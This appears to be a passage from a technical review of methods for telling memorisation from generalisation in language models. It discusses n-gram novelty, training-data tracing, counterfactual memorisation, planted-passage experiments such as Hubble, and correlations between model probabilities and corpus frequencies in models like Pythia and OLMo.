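Pythia produced more new combinations of neighbouring tokens than people do, but it repeated long runs from its corpus more often. RAVEN found the reverse. Merrill and colleagues suggest that Pythia's larger models and corpus may explain the difference. The mean suffix length rose from 4.2 tokens in the smallest Pythia model to 6.2 in the largest, compared with 4.7 in the human text.

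The kind of text may also matter. Many of Pythia's long copies were software licences and standard lines of code, and one run of 64 tokens from the Apache licence occurs about 45,000 times in the Pile. Files into which programmers have pasted a licence also score low on novelty, but a baseline of Reddit posts and papers will contain little text of this kind, so some of the gap at large n probably comes from comparing code with prose.

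The 10-gram novelty of a model's text depends more on how the model chooses each token than on its size. With ordinary random sampling, 93 percent of Pythia 12B's 10-grams were novel, compared with 69 percent when the model always chose the most probable token. In *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026), models also produced less matching text after ordinary requests than after prompts that supplied the start of a passage. Novelty figures from two studies are therefore comparable only if the studies used similar sampling methods and prompts.

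### When new wording means little

Nonsense can easily score high on novelty. *Measuring LLM Novelty As The Frontier Of Original And High-Quality Output* (2025) therefore takes the harmonic mean of n-gram originality o and a quality rating q, 2oq/(o + q), which is low if either is low.

In *Death of the Novel(ty)*, Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked 26 professional writers to judge expressions in published short stories and in passages by language models, including OLMo and OLMo 2. To count as creative, an expression had to be original, make sense by itself and fit its context. About 91 percent of the expressions in the top quarter for n-gram novelty did not strike the writers as creative. In the OLMo models' text, the more novel expressions fitted their context less well than the others, whereas in the stories by people they fitted equally well. For example, one writer criticised OLMo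 2's "each word spoken a thread in the slow weaving of trust" for mixing metaphors. A phrase that is not in the corpus may therefore be a mistake, which is poor evidence of generalisation.

Post-training also changes how much of a model's text matches the corpus. In *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave base models and their post-trained versions the same human-written openings and measured the average length of the longest match starting at each word. In all five kinds of text, including news, fiction and scientific abstracts, the matches were longest in the human originals, shorter in the base models' text and shortest in the post-trained models' text.

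The result for the human originals does not contradict the Pythia study. Anand and colleagues searched an index of public text from before 2023, which may well contain some of the originals, and the differences were largest where the index overlapped most with the originals' sources. They also used this index in place of the models' own training data. The comparison between base and post-trained models is more informative, because both wrote new text. It suggests that an assistant's answers match web text less partly because the assistant has its own style, wherever the content of the answers comes from.

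### Paraphrases

A model's output can repeat a document's content without sharing any long n-gram with it. In code, for example, variables can be renamed without changing what the program does. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) renamed variables in pieces of code and used OLMoTrace to look for the originals. Each new name split a match in two, and the fragments were so common that the true source no longer ranked first for pieces of code longer than 15 tokens.

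One remedy is to compare meanings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and texts with similar meanings have similar embeddings. Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity*, define the novelty of an output y as its distance from the closest document d in the corpus:

novelty(y) = min over d of (1 − cos(φ(y), φ(d))),

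where φ is the embedding and cos measures how closely two embeddings point in the same direction.

They applied this idea to the SmolLM and SmolLM2 models, whose complete pretraining corpora they indexed. For each output, they retrieved the 100 most similar passages and used a second model to compare the output with these passages more closely. They then divided the resulting similarity score by the typical score for human text from outside the corpus. A score of 1 means the output resembles the corpus as much as new human writing does, and higher scores mean less novelty.

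When the models continued a human-written text, SmolLM scored about 1 and SmolLM2 slightly more. Without context, both stayed closer to their corpora. On questions the models answered correctly, answers from the SmolLM2 versions with 1.7 billion parameters were less novel than answers from those with 360 million, and post-training on instructions increased novelty.

Davydov and colleagues' own example, a question about what happens if you swallow gum, casts some doubt on that last finding. The base model's reply, that it is not harmful, scored 4.88. The instruction-tuned model's reply, a warning about a blocked digestive system, scored 0.51. They count both replies as correct, but the reference answer is that the gum passes through the digestive system. Some of the added novelty may therefore be errors that the correctness test missed.

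Searching for exact text is more useful when the wording is deliberately unusual. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) gave models tasks in invented languages, with rules such as alternating between two word orders from clause to clause. It searched eight corpora for the prompts and answers and found none of them. This rules out a verbatim source in those corpora, but the models could still have been trained on similar puzzles.

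### Tracing moral arguments

In *One Model, Many Morals*, Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) used OLMoTrace's method to check whether a model copies its moral reasoning. They had OLMo 2 32B judge dilemmas and explain its judgements in English, Arabic, Chinese, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. They then traced 26,382 answers in English and about 7,000 in the other languages. Of the documents retrieved for the English answers, 96.4 percent came from pretraining, 0.8 percent from midtraining and 2.8 percent from post-training.

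Pretraining supplies about 97 percent of all documents in the index, according to the OLMoTrace paper by Liu and colleagues, so documents drawn at random would give nearly the same pretraining share as the matched ones. That share therefore doesn't show that the model learned its moral reasoning in pretraining. Post-training data account for 2.8 percent of the matched documents but only about 0.05 percent of the index, so they turned up roughly 50 times as often as their share would suggest. Farid and colleagues point out that this may reflect how the model expresses its reasoning rather than where it acquired the moral content, since post-training data contain many step-by-step explanations in the style of an assistant.

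The sources of the retrieved documents also varied by language. More than 90 percent of the documents retrieved for English answers came from DCLM, the main web collection in the corpus, compared with about half for Chinese and 18 percent for Russian. For Russian, midtraining and post-training data supplied much larger shares. OLMo 2 trained mostly on English, so there was less Russian web text to retrieve.

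About 3.1 percent of the tokens in the English answers overlapped with the retrieved spans, and Farid and colleagues conclude that the model abstracts from its training data more than it reproduces them. The other 97 percent of the text was not necessarily new. In the infini-gram study, over 90 percent of the tokens in unseen human text followed a run of at least four tokens that occurred in the corpus, and OLMo 2's corpus is more than ten times as large. The 3.1 percent figure is low because OLMoTrace discards most matches as too ordinary, and Farid and colleagues may have lowered it further by capping the density of matched spans at 0.05. Taking the same measurement on moral arguments that people wrote after the corpus was complete would show whether 3.1 percent is a small or large overlap.

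Correct and incorrect answers overlapped with the training data to the same extent, which is some evidence that the model does not get dilemmas right by copying longer passages. This is weaker evidence about whether it memorised the verdicts. Only about 1 percent of the matched tokens were in the part of the answer that states the decision, but that part is so short that a memorised verdict would not produce a long match.

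Among the documents that came up most often were a textbook chapter on ethical decision-making in management, which appeared 10,923 times, and an online debate about utilitarianism, which appeared 10,278 times. These results suggest that the search was matching answers that name ethical theories with pages that name the same theories. The model may have learned to weigh harms from novels, advice columns and court reports, which this search would not find if they share no distinctive phrase with the model's answers.

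Liu and colleagues warn against assuming that the documents OLMoTrace retrieves caused the output, and Farid and colleagues say the same of their own results. *Quantifying the Agreement Between Data-Influence and Data-Similarity to Understand LLM Behavior* (2026) likewise classes OLMoTrace as a measure of similarity, not influence. If a phrase occurs in 500 documents, OLMoTrace shows at most ten, and the model might have written the same words without training on any of those ten. It might even have done so without any of the 500, if the wording follows naturally from what came before. To find out, researchers have to compare models that trained on the passage with models that did not.

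## Telling a memorised passage from one the model could have guessed

The usual way to check whether a model has memorised a passage is to give it the opening and see whether it continues word for word. In a typical version of this extraction test, the prompt is 50 tokens from a training document, the model always picks its most probable next token, and the passage counts as memorised if the model's next 50 tokens match the original.

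A model may pass a memorisation test by working out the continuation, as it could when counting from 1 to 1000. Nobody could work out the exact wording of a software licence, so a model that recites one has memorised it, but perhaps from any of thousands of copies other than the one being tested.

### How often a model passes by guessing

In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) ran the test on text that the model should not have seen in training. They took 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries dated from January 2021 to December 2023, when OLMo 2's training data ends, and 5,000 from entries dated 2024. With continuations of 10 tokens, the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 reproduced 7.5 percent of the older passages and about 1.8 percent of the newer ones, so ordinary prediction could account for roughly a quarter of the apparent memorisation.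 With 50 tokens, it reproduced 0.74 percent of the older passages and only one of the newer ones, whose text turned out to be in the training data. Long exact continuations are therefore much better evidence of memorisation than short ones.

The same comparison can be made for a single passage, using the probability that the model gives to the true continuation. If N control passages from outside the training data are available, the passage's p-value is

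p = (1 + number of controls with at least as high a probability) / (N + 1).

If four of 999 controls score at least as high as the passage, p is 5/1000, or 0.005. A researcher who accepts a false-positive rate of 1 percent would call this passage memorised. The calculation is only valid if the controls resemble the passage in source, format and length. A Sherlock Holmes story has no perfect control, because there can be no new stories by Arthur Conan Doyle to compare it with. A high p-value doesn't show that the model failed to memorise the passage, because a different prompt might lead the model to reproduce it.

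### Training with and without the passage

Controls show how predictable similar passages are, but not how predictable this one would have been. Counterfactual memorisation measures that directly. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, define it for a training document x as

mem(x) = mean of M(A(S), x) over subsets S that contain x − mean of M(A(S), x) over subsets S that do not.

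Here S is a random subset of the corpus, A(S) is the model trained on it, and M is the model's score on x. The score is per-token accuracy, which is the share of tokens in x for which the model's top prediction is correct when it is given the true text up to that point.

Suppose a corpus contains a page of multiplication tables and the minutes of a village meeting, and models trained on both predict 90 percent of the tokens in each. Models trained without the multiplication tables predict 85 percent of the tables' tokens, so the tables' counterfactual memorisation is 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05. Models trained without the minutes predict only 10 percent of the minutes' tokens, so the minutes' counterfactual memorisation is 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80. An extraction test could give the same result for both documents.

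Retraining separately for every document would be impractical, so Zhang and colleagues trained one set of 400 models on each of three datasets. Each model was trained on a random quarter of its dataset's roughly two million documents. Any one document was therefore in the training data of about 100 models and missing from about 300, and the difference between the two groups' mean scores is the estimate for that document. The groups are different for each document, so the same 400 models can provide estimates for all two million.

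In a collection of news articles, a report in all capitals scored 0.65, and a story about a Texas student's suspension scored 0.28. Templated articles about stock options scored about 0.04. Some badly formatted documents also scored low, because even models trained on them could not predict them.

These figures are not a reliable guide to current models. Zhang and colleagues trained models with about 112 million parameters for 60 passes over the data, which gives far more opportunity to memorise than one or two passes over a large corpus. Repeating the experiment with 400 models the size of Olmo 3 would be prohibitively expensive.

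A low score is also ambiguous. The multiplication tables score low because a model can work them out, whereas the stock-option articles score low because removing one leaves others from the same template in the corpus, and a model could have memorised the template from those. Counterfactual memorisation measures dependence on one document, so a model could recite a licence perfectly even though every file containing it scores close to zero. Researchers would have to remove all the copies together to find out whether the model could have written the licence without memorising it.

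### A stricter measure and a cheaper one

Ghosh and colleagues argue that even counterfactual memorisation counts too many passages as memorised. They imagine an English speaker and a German speaker who both learn a German paragraph by heart. The German speaker relies less on memory, because someone who knows the language can predict many of the words. A model also learns more of a language as it trains, so Ghosh and colleagues ask how well it could ever have predicted the passage without training on it.

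Their measure, contextual memorisation, compares losses. Let L(e) be the loss on a passage after e passes through the data (epochs) for a model that trains on the passage. Let L\* be the lowest loss at any epoch for a model that trains on everything else. The score is

(L\* − L(e)) / L\*,

and it counts as zero until L(e) falls below L\*. Counterfactual memorisation, as they calculate it, uses the other model's loss at the same epoch instead of its lowest loss. Suppose that after three epochs the loss is 1.5 with the passage and 2.0 without it, but that the model without it later reaches 1.0. The counterfactual score at epoch three is (2.0 − 1.5)/2.0 = 0.25, while the contextual score is zero. If the loss with the passage later falls to 0.4, the contextual score is (1.0 − 0.4)/1.0 = 0.6.

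The two measures differ most when training repeats the data many times. In a single pass through a large corpus, the loss on an unseen passage probably keeps falling until near the end, so its lowest and final values should be similar.

Measuring contextual memorisation normally requires a separate training run for every passage. Ghosh and colleagues avoid this by using an unseen string that is equally frequent in the language. This works in their artificial languages, where the grammar determines the frequency of every string, but it is harder to apply to ordinary prose.

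They also tried a fixed threshold on the loss, which works much like an extraction test. When they trained Mistral-7B on an artificial language, three strings crossed the threshold at epochs 6, 10 and 12, the most frequent first. The contextual measure reversed this order, because the most frequent string shared many grammatical rules with the others and the model could predict it well without training on it. More training data also increased memorisation when measured by the fixed threshold, but reduced it when measured contextually. An extraction test may therefore count better knowledge of a language as more memorisation.

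The prior-aware metric avoids retraining altogether. Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, split a training passage into an opening p and a continuation s. They count the passage as memorised if

P(s | p) > m and P(s | p) / P(s) > n.

The first condition requires the model to be reasonably likely to produce the continuation, s. The second requires s to be much more likely after its own opening than after others. The estimate of P(s) is the average probability of s after 5,000 openings drawn at random from the training data. If a name has a probability of 0.5 after its own opening, the ratio is 5 when its average probability after the others is 0.1, and 5,000 when that average is 0.0001.

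Tiwari and colleagues retrained a small GPT-2 model without each of 50 passages to measure counterfactual memorisation, and found that it had a correlation of 0.71 with this ratio. They also applied the metric to the OPT and Llama models. In the largest models, between 55 and 90 percent of the passages that met the first condition failed the second. This share was highest when the continuation was a name of four tokens. Even among passages that occur only once in the Pile, about 40 percent failed.

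This last figure seems to conflict with the finding that OLMo 2 almost never guesses 50 tokens correctly. This may be partly because a passage can occur only once as a whole while its second half, or a close variant, occurs in many documents. The model would then have memorised the text, but not from that passage. The first condition is also lenient, since it requires a probability of only 1 in 10,000 for 50-token continuations.

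The metric has a more basic weakness, because it only discounts continuations that are common after all sorts of text. The sequence "501, 502, 503" is very unlikely after a random web page and almost certain after "498, 499, 500". Its ratio would be very large, so the metric would probably count it as memorised. The metric can help filter out common names and phrases, but not text that a model can work out from the opening.

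### Planting passages in the training data

In an ordinary corpus, it is hard to tell whether a model memorised a sentence because it was repeated or because it was easy to learn. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) addressed this by choosing at random how often each inserted passage would appear. They trained models with 1 and 8 billion parameters on 100 and 500 billion tokens of web text. Each of the four combinations has a standard model and a perturbed model, trained the same way except that the passages were inserted into the perturbed model's data.

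The inserted texts were of three kinds:

- Passages of 1,000 characters from popular and obscure books and from recent Wikipedia articles, along with one sentence from each of many pairs of paraphrases.
- Biographies of invented people, with details such as birthplace, university and email address, as well as extracts from court cases and chat logs.
- Questions and answers from test sets, including MMLU, PopQA (factual questions) and WinoGrande (puzzles about what a word refers to).

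Most texts appeared 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, though the smaller datasets used fewer levels. Together, the copies made up 0.08 percent of the smaller corpus and 0.016 percent of the larger one. The team removed 7,540 web documents that overlapped with the inserted texts, to keep the copy counts accurate. The texts with zero copies serve as controls within the perturbed model.

The table shows how well loss alone separates inserted texts from these controls in the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens. The figures are AUCs, so 0.5 means random guessing and 1 means perfect separation.

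| Inserted text | 1 copy | 4 copies | 16 copies | 64 copies | 256 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passages from obscure books | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Biographies | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| MMLU questions | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

This method could barely detect a passage from a single copy. Detection required more copies with the smaller model, for which the AUC on book passages was only 0.73 after 64 copies.

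The same number of copies produced less memorisation in the larger corpus on nearly all the tasks. Wei and colleagues call this dilution. The copies in the larger corpus are a smaller share of the text and further apart, and the experiment doesn't show how much each difference contributes.

The amount of memorisation also depended on how it was measured. For Wikipedia passages in the 8-billion-parameter model trained on the smaller corpus, the loss differed clearly from the controls after 4 copies, but exact continuation showed a difference only from 16 copies.

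After training on 16 copies of a biography, the same model supplied missing details with close to 100 percent accuracy when the prompt contained the biography up to that point, but it did much worse when the prompt contained only the name. Some correct answers needed no memorising, since even the standard models could sometimes guess an invented person's nationality from the name. When the team replaced the exact copies with many rewordings of each biography, the 8-billion-parameter model became better at recovering details from the name alone, at least at high levels of repetition.

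Training on test questions carried over less to related questions. For models trained on the smaller corpus, inserting one copy of questions from PopQA and two other tests raised accuracy on those questions, but mostly not on others from the same tests. Each WinoGrande puzzle has a twin with nearly the same wording and the opposite answer. The perturbed models did worse on the twins of inserted puzzles than on unrelated puzzles, which suggests that they were reproducing the familiar answer. Training on reworded MMLU questions did not help with the originals either, but models trained on the smaller corpus score near chance on MMLU anyway, so a more capable model might have improved.

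The controls can easily fail when test items share text. In ELLie, an inserted test set about sentences with omitted words, many items have the same first sentence. Some of these items were zero-copy controls, while related ones were inserted many times. The perturbed models then answered more than half of the supposedly unseen items correctly, compared with almost none for the standard models, so Wei and colleagues ruled out using the test to study dilution.

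To study timing, they trained six more models with 1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, inserting the texts during only one half or quarter of training. When all the copies came in the first quarter, the final model had not memorised them. When they came in the last quarter, it had memorised more than a model that received them throughout training. Across checkpoints, memorisation rose while the copies were being inserted and faded after they stopped.

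Hubble needed far fewer models than the 400-model method because it gives averages for groups of passages rather than a reliable score for each passage. The smallest models took about 1,130 GPU-hours each, and the whole project took about 200,000.

### Repetition, recency and practical extraction

Observations of the OLMo models also show extraction rising with repetition, as in Hubble. In *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, the extraction rate for Olmo 3 was 0.2 percent for passages that occur once in its corpus, 0.9 percent for those that occur two to nine times, and 2.8 percent for those that occur ten or more times. The 0.2 percent figure is based on only 86 passages.

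*Studying Memorization Dynamics in Large Language Models Across Pre-Training* (2026) tracked memorisation across OLMo 2 13B's checkpoints. Memorisation again increased with repetition, but recency also mattered. Text from the final cooldown phase was significantly easier to extract than earlier text, even though the model had trained on it fewer times.

The effect of timing is less clear for single copies. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) compared an OLMo 2 training run that included copies of certain documents with a control run without them. At most 21 percent of a copy's peak effect survived to the end of training when the copy came early, and 82 percent when it came late. Yet the effect remaining at the end was about the same for copies placed anywhere in the first 90 percent of the run. Early copies must therefore have had a larger effect at first, which offset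 their greater loss. The paper attributes this balance to the learning-rate schedule, which controls how strongly each batch of data changes the model, and warns that other schedules could give a different result. A difference in schedules may be why early insertions left a trace here but not in Hubble.

Some memorisation begins early and lasts. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) found that a large fraction of memorisation in the Pythia models arises very early in pretraining, before basic generalisation has appeared. The study includes very frequent sequences, which a model has less chance to forget because they keep recurring in training.

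The OLMo 2 13B study also distinguishes a passage's likelihood, which is the probability the model gives it, from its extractability, which is whether someone can get the model to produce it by supplying the opening. A less likely passage can be easier to extract. Suppose a model gives each of 50 correct tokens a probability of 0.9. The whole continuation has a probability of 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.005, but a model that always picks the most probable token will reproduce it perfectly. Now suppose 49 tokens have a probability of 0.99 and one has 0.4, with a wrong alternative at 0.5. The continuation has a much higher probability, about 0.24, but the model will pick the wrong token and fail the test.

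The study found such a divergence in merged models, whose weights are the average of several trained models' weights. Their losses suggested less overfitting to the training data, but passages were often easier to extract from them than from any of the models averaged. Loss alone would therefore have been a poor measure of what the merged models could reproduce.

Cooper and colleagues found an even wider gap with *The Da Vinci Code* and Llama 3.1 70B. As a control, they used a book by the same author published after the model's training data ends. By this comparison, the model had memorised 68.5 percent of *The Da Vinci Code*, but only 12.3 percent was likely to appear verbatim within 100,000 attempts. Some of the rest was so unlikely that generating it would take longer than the age of the universe. The lower figure matters more for what users might extract, but the higher one is more relevant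 to whether the model learned the wording, because it includes passages that the model would almost never write out yet predicts far better than comparable new prose.

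## Comparing a model's probabilities with frequencies in its corpus

Extraction tests need passages long enough to be hard to guess, but many answers are only a word or two. For example, one question in TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, is which European country was the first to abolish capital punishment, and the listed answer is Norway. Finding "Norway" in a corpus is not evidence that a model copied it, but a researcher can count how often the word appears in the same document as phrases from the question. Wang and colleagues measure distributional memorisation by checking how closely a model's probabilities follow these counts.

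### From pairs of phrases to a rank correlation

Wang and colleagues begin by pairing phrases from the questions with phrases from the answers. They compute an embedding for every n-gram and keep the pairs with similar embeddings. In translation, for example, "results of the vote" is paired with "resultados de la votación". For trivia questions, the cosine similarity must be at least 0.75 for 3-grams and 0.65 for 5-grams. Moving the cut-off between 0.7 and 0.8 did not change the trend on TriviaQA, but they warn that the quality of the pairs depends heavily on how they are filtered.

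Next they search the corpus with WIMBD, count how often the two phrases of each pair occur in the same document, and drop the pairs that never do. The counts give the task-gram probability:

P(answer phrase | question phrase) = C(question phrase, answer phrase) / C(question phrase).

If 10,000 documents contain the German word "Morgen" and 300 of those also contain "Tomorrow", the task-gram probability of "Tomorrow" given "Morgen" is 0.03. The researchers compare this with the probability the model gives to "Tomorrow" after the whole German sentence. When a test item contains several pairs, they combine them so that each item has one corpus value and one model value.

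Finally they calculate Spearman's rank correlation between the two sets of values. Here is an example with invented figures for five pairs:

| Question phrase and answer | Corpus value | Model value | Corpus rank | Model rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| capital of France, Paris | 0.40 | 0.70 | 1 | 1 |
| capital of Japan, Tokyo | 0.20 | 0.30 | 2 | 3 |
| capital of Peru, Lima | 0.10 | 0.45 | 3 | 2 |
| capital of Ghana, Accra | 0.05 | 0.05 | 4 | 4 |
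| capital of Bhutan, Thimphu | 0.01 | 0.02 | 5 | 5 |

With d for the difference between the two ranks of a pair and n for the number of pairs,

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1)) = 1 − (6 × 2) / (5 × 24) = 0.9.

The value of ρ depends only on the order of the pairs, so it doesn't matter that the model is far more confident of Paris than the corpus frequency would suggest. Five pairs would be too few for a real study, because a random order has a 5 in 120 chance of agreeing with the corpus at least this well.

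A model's probabilities can also be compared with those of an ∞-gram language model, which predicts each word from the longest run of words before it that occurs in the corpus. In the altered bat-and-ball puzzle, that run might be only "the ball costs", and the prediction would then not depend on the prices. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) found that on TriviaQA the matching context was four tokens or fewer in 72 percent of cases and more than eight in 1.3 percent.

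A task-gram model can connect a phrase at the start of a question with the answer, however much text lies between them. But it also counts documents in which the two phrases are unrelated.

### Results for trivia, exams, translation and arithmetic

Wang and colleagues applied both measures to Pythia models of different sizes and the Pile. Besides TriviaQA, they used MMLU and WMT, a set of news sentences to translate between European languages. They divided MMLU's 57 subjects into those that mostly require knowledge and those that mostly require reasoning.

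| Task | Task-gram correlation | Change with model size |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Above 0.35 for 3-grams | Rises |
| MMLU, knowledge subjects | Above 0.25 for 3-grams | Falls |
| MMLU, reasoning subjects | Strongest for 5-grams | Falls |
| WMT translation | Not statistically significant | No significant values at any size |

The paper's text gives two incompatible correlations for 5-grams on TriviaQA, one below 0.25 and one above 0.35. The lower one fits the paper's conclusion that short phrases far apart matter more than long ones. The ∞-gram correlation was below 0.25 on TriviaQA, and it never exceeded the task-gram correlation on either TriviaQA or MMLU.

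Larger models did better on all these tasks, and Wang and colleagues used whether the correlation rose or fell to explain the improvement. On TriviaQA it rose along with accuracy, and they conclude that answering trivia depends on memorisation. On MMLU it fell while accuracy rose, which they attribute to generalisation. They illustrate the difference with an MMLU question about a photon detector that registers each photon with probability 0.1. If 100 photons arrive, it detects 10 on average, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 3. A student would normally calculate this, but would have to recall which country abolished capital punishment first.

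The division of MMLU into knowledge and reasoning subjects is debatable, however. Logical fallacies and astronomy are classed as knowledge, and professional law and high-school biology as reasoning. A different division could change the gap between the two groups.

Translation quality was higher for languages whose phrase pairs are more frequent in the Pile, but the models' probabilities did not follow those frequencies. Wang and colleagues suggest that the relevant text taught the models to translate, and that some of this skill carries over from one language to another. An earlier version of the study also found that models with fewer than about 400 million parameters produced nearly useless translations, however many phrase pairs the corpus contained.

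They also tested early OLMo models against Dolma. On GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, accuracy again rose with the number of matching phrase pairs. On MMLU, in the earlier version of the study, they used a linear regression to measure how well the corpus values predicted the model's. The share of variance explained (R²) was 0.42 for the 7-billion-parameter base model and 0.51 after instruction tuning. The tuning data contained none of the relevant pairs, so they suggest that tuning helped the model use what it had learned in pretraining.

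### Rewriting the prompt

If trivia depends on memorisation and arithmetic on generalisation, the two should benefit from different instructions. Wang and colleagues had a language model repeatedly rewrite the instruction for each task. The aim in one condition was to use phrases that are frequent in the corpus, and in the other to avoid them while keeping the instruction clear. For GSM8K, the instruction's 3-grams appeared in the Pile about 45,000 times on average in the first condition and 43 times in the second. Wang and colleagues recommend instructions that overlap more with the corpus for knowledge tasks and less for reasoning tasks.

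This test is weak evidence about memorisation because the instructions differ in more than their frequency. For OLMo, the common version of the GSM8K instruction asks for simple, clear steps that solve the problem "efficiently", while the rare version asks the model to explain "each calculation and logical step". Models often do better at arithmetic when they write out more working, so the rare version could help even if all its phrases were common. A better test would compare many common and rare paraphrases that ask for exactly the same thing. Pythia also solved fewer than 5 percent of the GSM8K problems, so any effect of the instruction would be hard to detect.

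### Do larger models follow their corpus less?

When translating, larger Pythia models produced more phrase pairs that never occur together in a Pile document. This appears to contradict the Rusty-DAWG study, in which larger Pythia models repeated longer runs of text from the same corpus. Wang and colleagues respond that the Rusty-DAWG prompts came from the Pile's validation set, which resembles the training data and may encourage a model to reproduce it. They argue that translation is a less familiar task that requires the model to generalise.

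That may be part of the explanation, but the two studies also count different things. An English phrase and its Spanish translation can each occur thousands of times in the Pile without appearing in the same document. A model that pairs them produces a new combination of familiar phrases, so its translation could be novel by one measure but not by the other.

Better translation also raises the count of new pairs. Two phrases form a pair only if they have similar meanings, and a bad translation contains few phrases that match the source. In one of the study's examples, the 410-million-parameter Pythia translated a plan to stabilise the financial sector as a proposal from a regional development commission for social security. This is not a copy of the right translation, but it yields no pair for the plan. The share of a model's pairs that are new would be more informative than the number of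 new pairs.

Other evidence suggests that larger models rely less on short phrases. *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (2026) compared Pythia's next-word predictions with scores from 5-gram counts. The rank correlation fell from 0.57 for the model with 70 million parameters to 0.44 for the one with 2.8 billion. It was also lower for models trained on the deduplicated Pile. The 5-gram counts came from Wikipedia rather than the Pile, so the absolute values are hard to interpret. The fall with size is easier to explain, since a larger model can make more use of earlier words that fall outside the 5-gram.

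For trivia, the effect of model size depends on the measure. In the published version of Wang and colleagues' study, the correlation on TriviaQA rises with size. The earlier version used total pair counts and a linear regression instead of conditional probabilities and ranks, and its fit on TriviaQA first fell with size and then rose slightly. The researchers concluded from this that small models memorise and large ones generalise. Both versions test Pythia on the same questions, so anyone making a claim about how memorisation changes with size should state the measure used.

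### What a low correlation can mean

The study treats a low correlation as a sign of generalisation, and Wang and colleagues give an example of why it might be one. Statements that the sky is blue and that the ocean is blue are both common, but the sentence "The color of the sky is the same as the ocean" is rare. A model that had learned both colours could infer that they match and give "ocean" a high probability in that sentence. Because of that inference, the probability would differ from the corpus frequency.

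A low correlation can have causes other than generalisation. A model with random weights would have a correlation of about zero, so it would seem to generalise perfectly. A model that had memorised every capital city might give each correct answer a probability of about 0.999. The tiny differences between those probabilities might be unrelated to corpus frequency, so the correlation could be low despite perfect memorisation.

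Noise in the counts also lowers the correlation. If most pairs in a set occur in only one or two documents, their ranking by count is largely due to chance, and even a model that followed its training data closely would correlate poorly with the counts. This could explain part of the gap between TriviaQA and MMLU, since MMLU covers more specialised knowledge. Noise alone cannot explain why the correlation on MMLU falls as models grow, because the corpus counts are the same for every model.

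Wang and colleagues compare the correlation with accuracy, which helps to rule out inability as the reason for a weak correlation. But this comparison needs models that can do the task, and Pythia performs poorly on MMLU and GSM8K, so there is little ability for generalisation to explain. Translation is better evidence because the larger models produce usable translations. Even there, a correlation that is not statistically significant may be small rather than absent.

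The calculation also drops every pair that never occurs in the corpus, although a correct answer to a question none of whose pairs occur there would be stronger evidence of generalisation than any correlation. Researchers could report accuracy on those questions separately, after checking the corpus for paraphrases.

### Frequent facts are also easier facts

A high correlation is ambiguous too. Documents mention Paris as the capital of France far more often than Thimphu as the capital of Bhutan. They also state the fact about Paris in more ways, and mention many related facts from which a model could infer it, such as where the French president lives. If a model gives the correct capital a higher probability for France than for Bhutan, the reason may not be how often "Paris" and "capital of France" occur together.

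*Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found a correlation of 0.93 between the logarithm of a fact's frequency and the probability that OLMo recalled it correctly after about 1.7 trillion tokens of training. The paper attributes this to memorisation. Repetition very likely contributes, since Hubble produced the same pattern by inserting invented biographies at random frequencies. But the correlation alone can't separate the effect of repetition from everything else that makes well-known facts easier to recall. Comparing facts of equal frequency isn't enough either, because, as Ghosh and colleagues point out, equally frequent strings can still differ in complexity and in how much context a model needs to produce them.

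Results from during training also complicate the claim about trivia. Li and colleagues calculated the ∞-gram correlation on TriviaQA at successive checkpoints of Pythia models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. The correlation rose to a peak, then levelled off or fell slightly. Accuracy rose sharply only around when the correlation stopped rising, so most of the improvement came after the models had learned the short-range statistics that the ∞-gram model captures. This doesn't rule out memorisation, because the models may have been learning links between more distant phrases, which a task-gram model could detect.

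### The same fact in two directions

Researchers can hold a fact's difficulty roughly constant by stating it in both directions, as He and colleagues did with the Maradona brothers. Both statements contain the same two names and are true for the same reason.

The researchers took facts about siblings, married couples, twinned towns and neighbouring places from Wikidata5M, a large database. They put each fact to the model as a question and as a statement, with up to six names for each person or place, which gives up to 36 wordings. They counted a fact as recognised if the model accepted any wording. The table gives the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2's results on questions in which one name occurs at least 100,000 times in Dolma.

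| Relation | Occurrences of the rarer name | Accepted with frequent name first | Accepted with rarer name first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Married couples | Up to 1,000 | 71% | 45% |
| | 1,000 to 10,000 | 77% | 59% |
| | 10,000 to 100,000 | 75% | 66% |
| Siblings | Up to 1,000 | 79% | 68% |
| | 1,000 to 10,000 | 84% | 80% |
| | 10,000 to 100,000 | 84% | 84% |

To test whether the order matters, they used McNemar's test, which ignores facts that the model accepts or rejects in both directions. If a is the number of facts accepted only in the first direction and b the number accepted only in the second, the statistic is (a − b)²/(a + b). For married couples, the difference was highly significant in all three frequency bands. When both names were frequent, the order made no significant difference for any of the four relations.

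This is better evidence for an effect of frequency than a correlation across unrelated facts would be. A model that had fully learned what "sibling" means should accept both directions equally often, and OLMo 2 did not. He and colleagues suspect that famous people are more often the subject of a sentence and that, because subjects usually come first, the model learned the fact mainly in one direction. But they counted only how often each name occurs, not how often it is a subject.

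A simpler possible explanation is that the model more readily answers "yes" when a question starts with a famous name. The study asked only about true facts, so it cannot distinguish this bias from recognising a fact. Asking about false marriages and siblings in both orders would test this. If the model also accepted more false facts with the famous name first, the bias would explain at least part of the asymmetry.

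### Judging how popular something is

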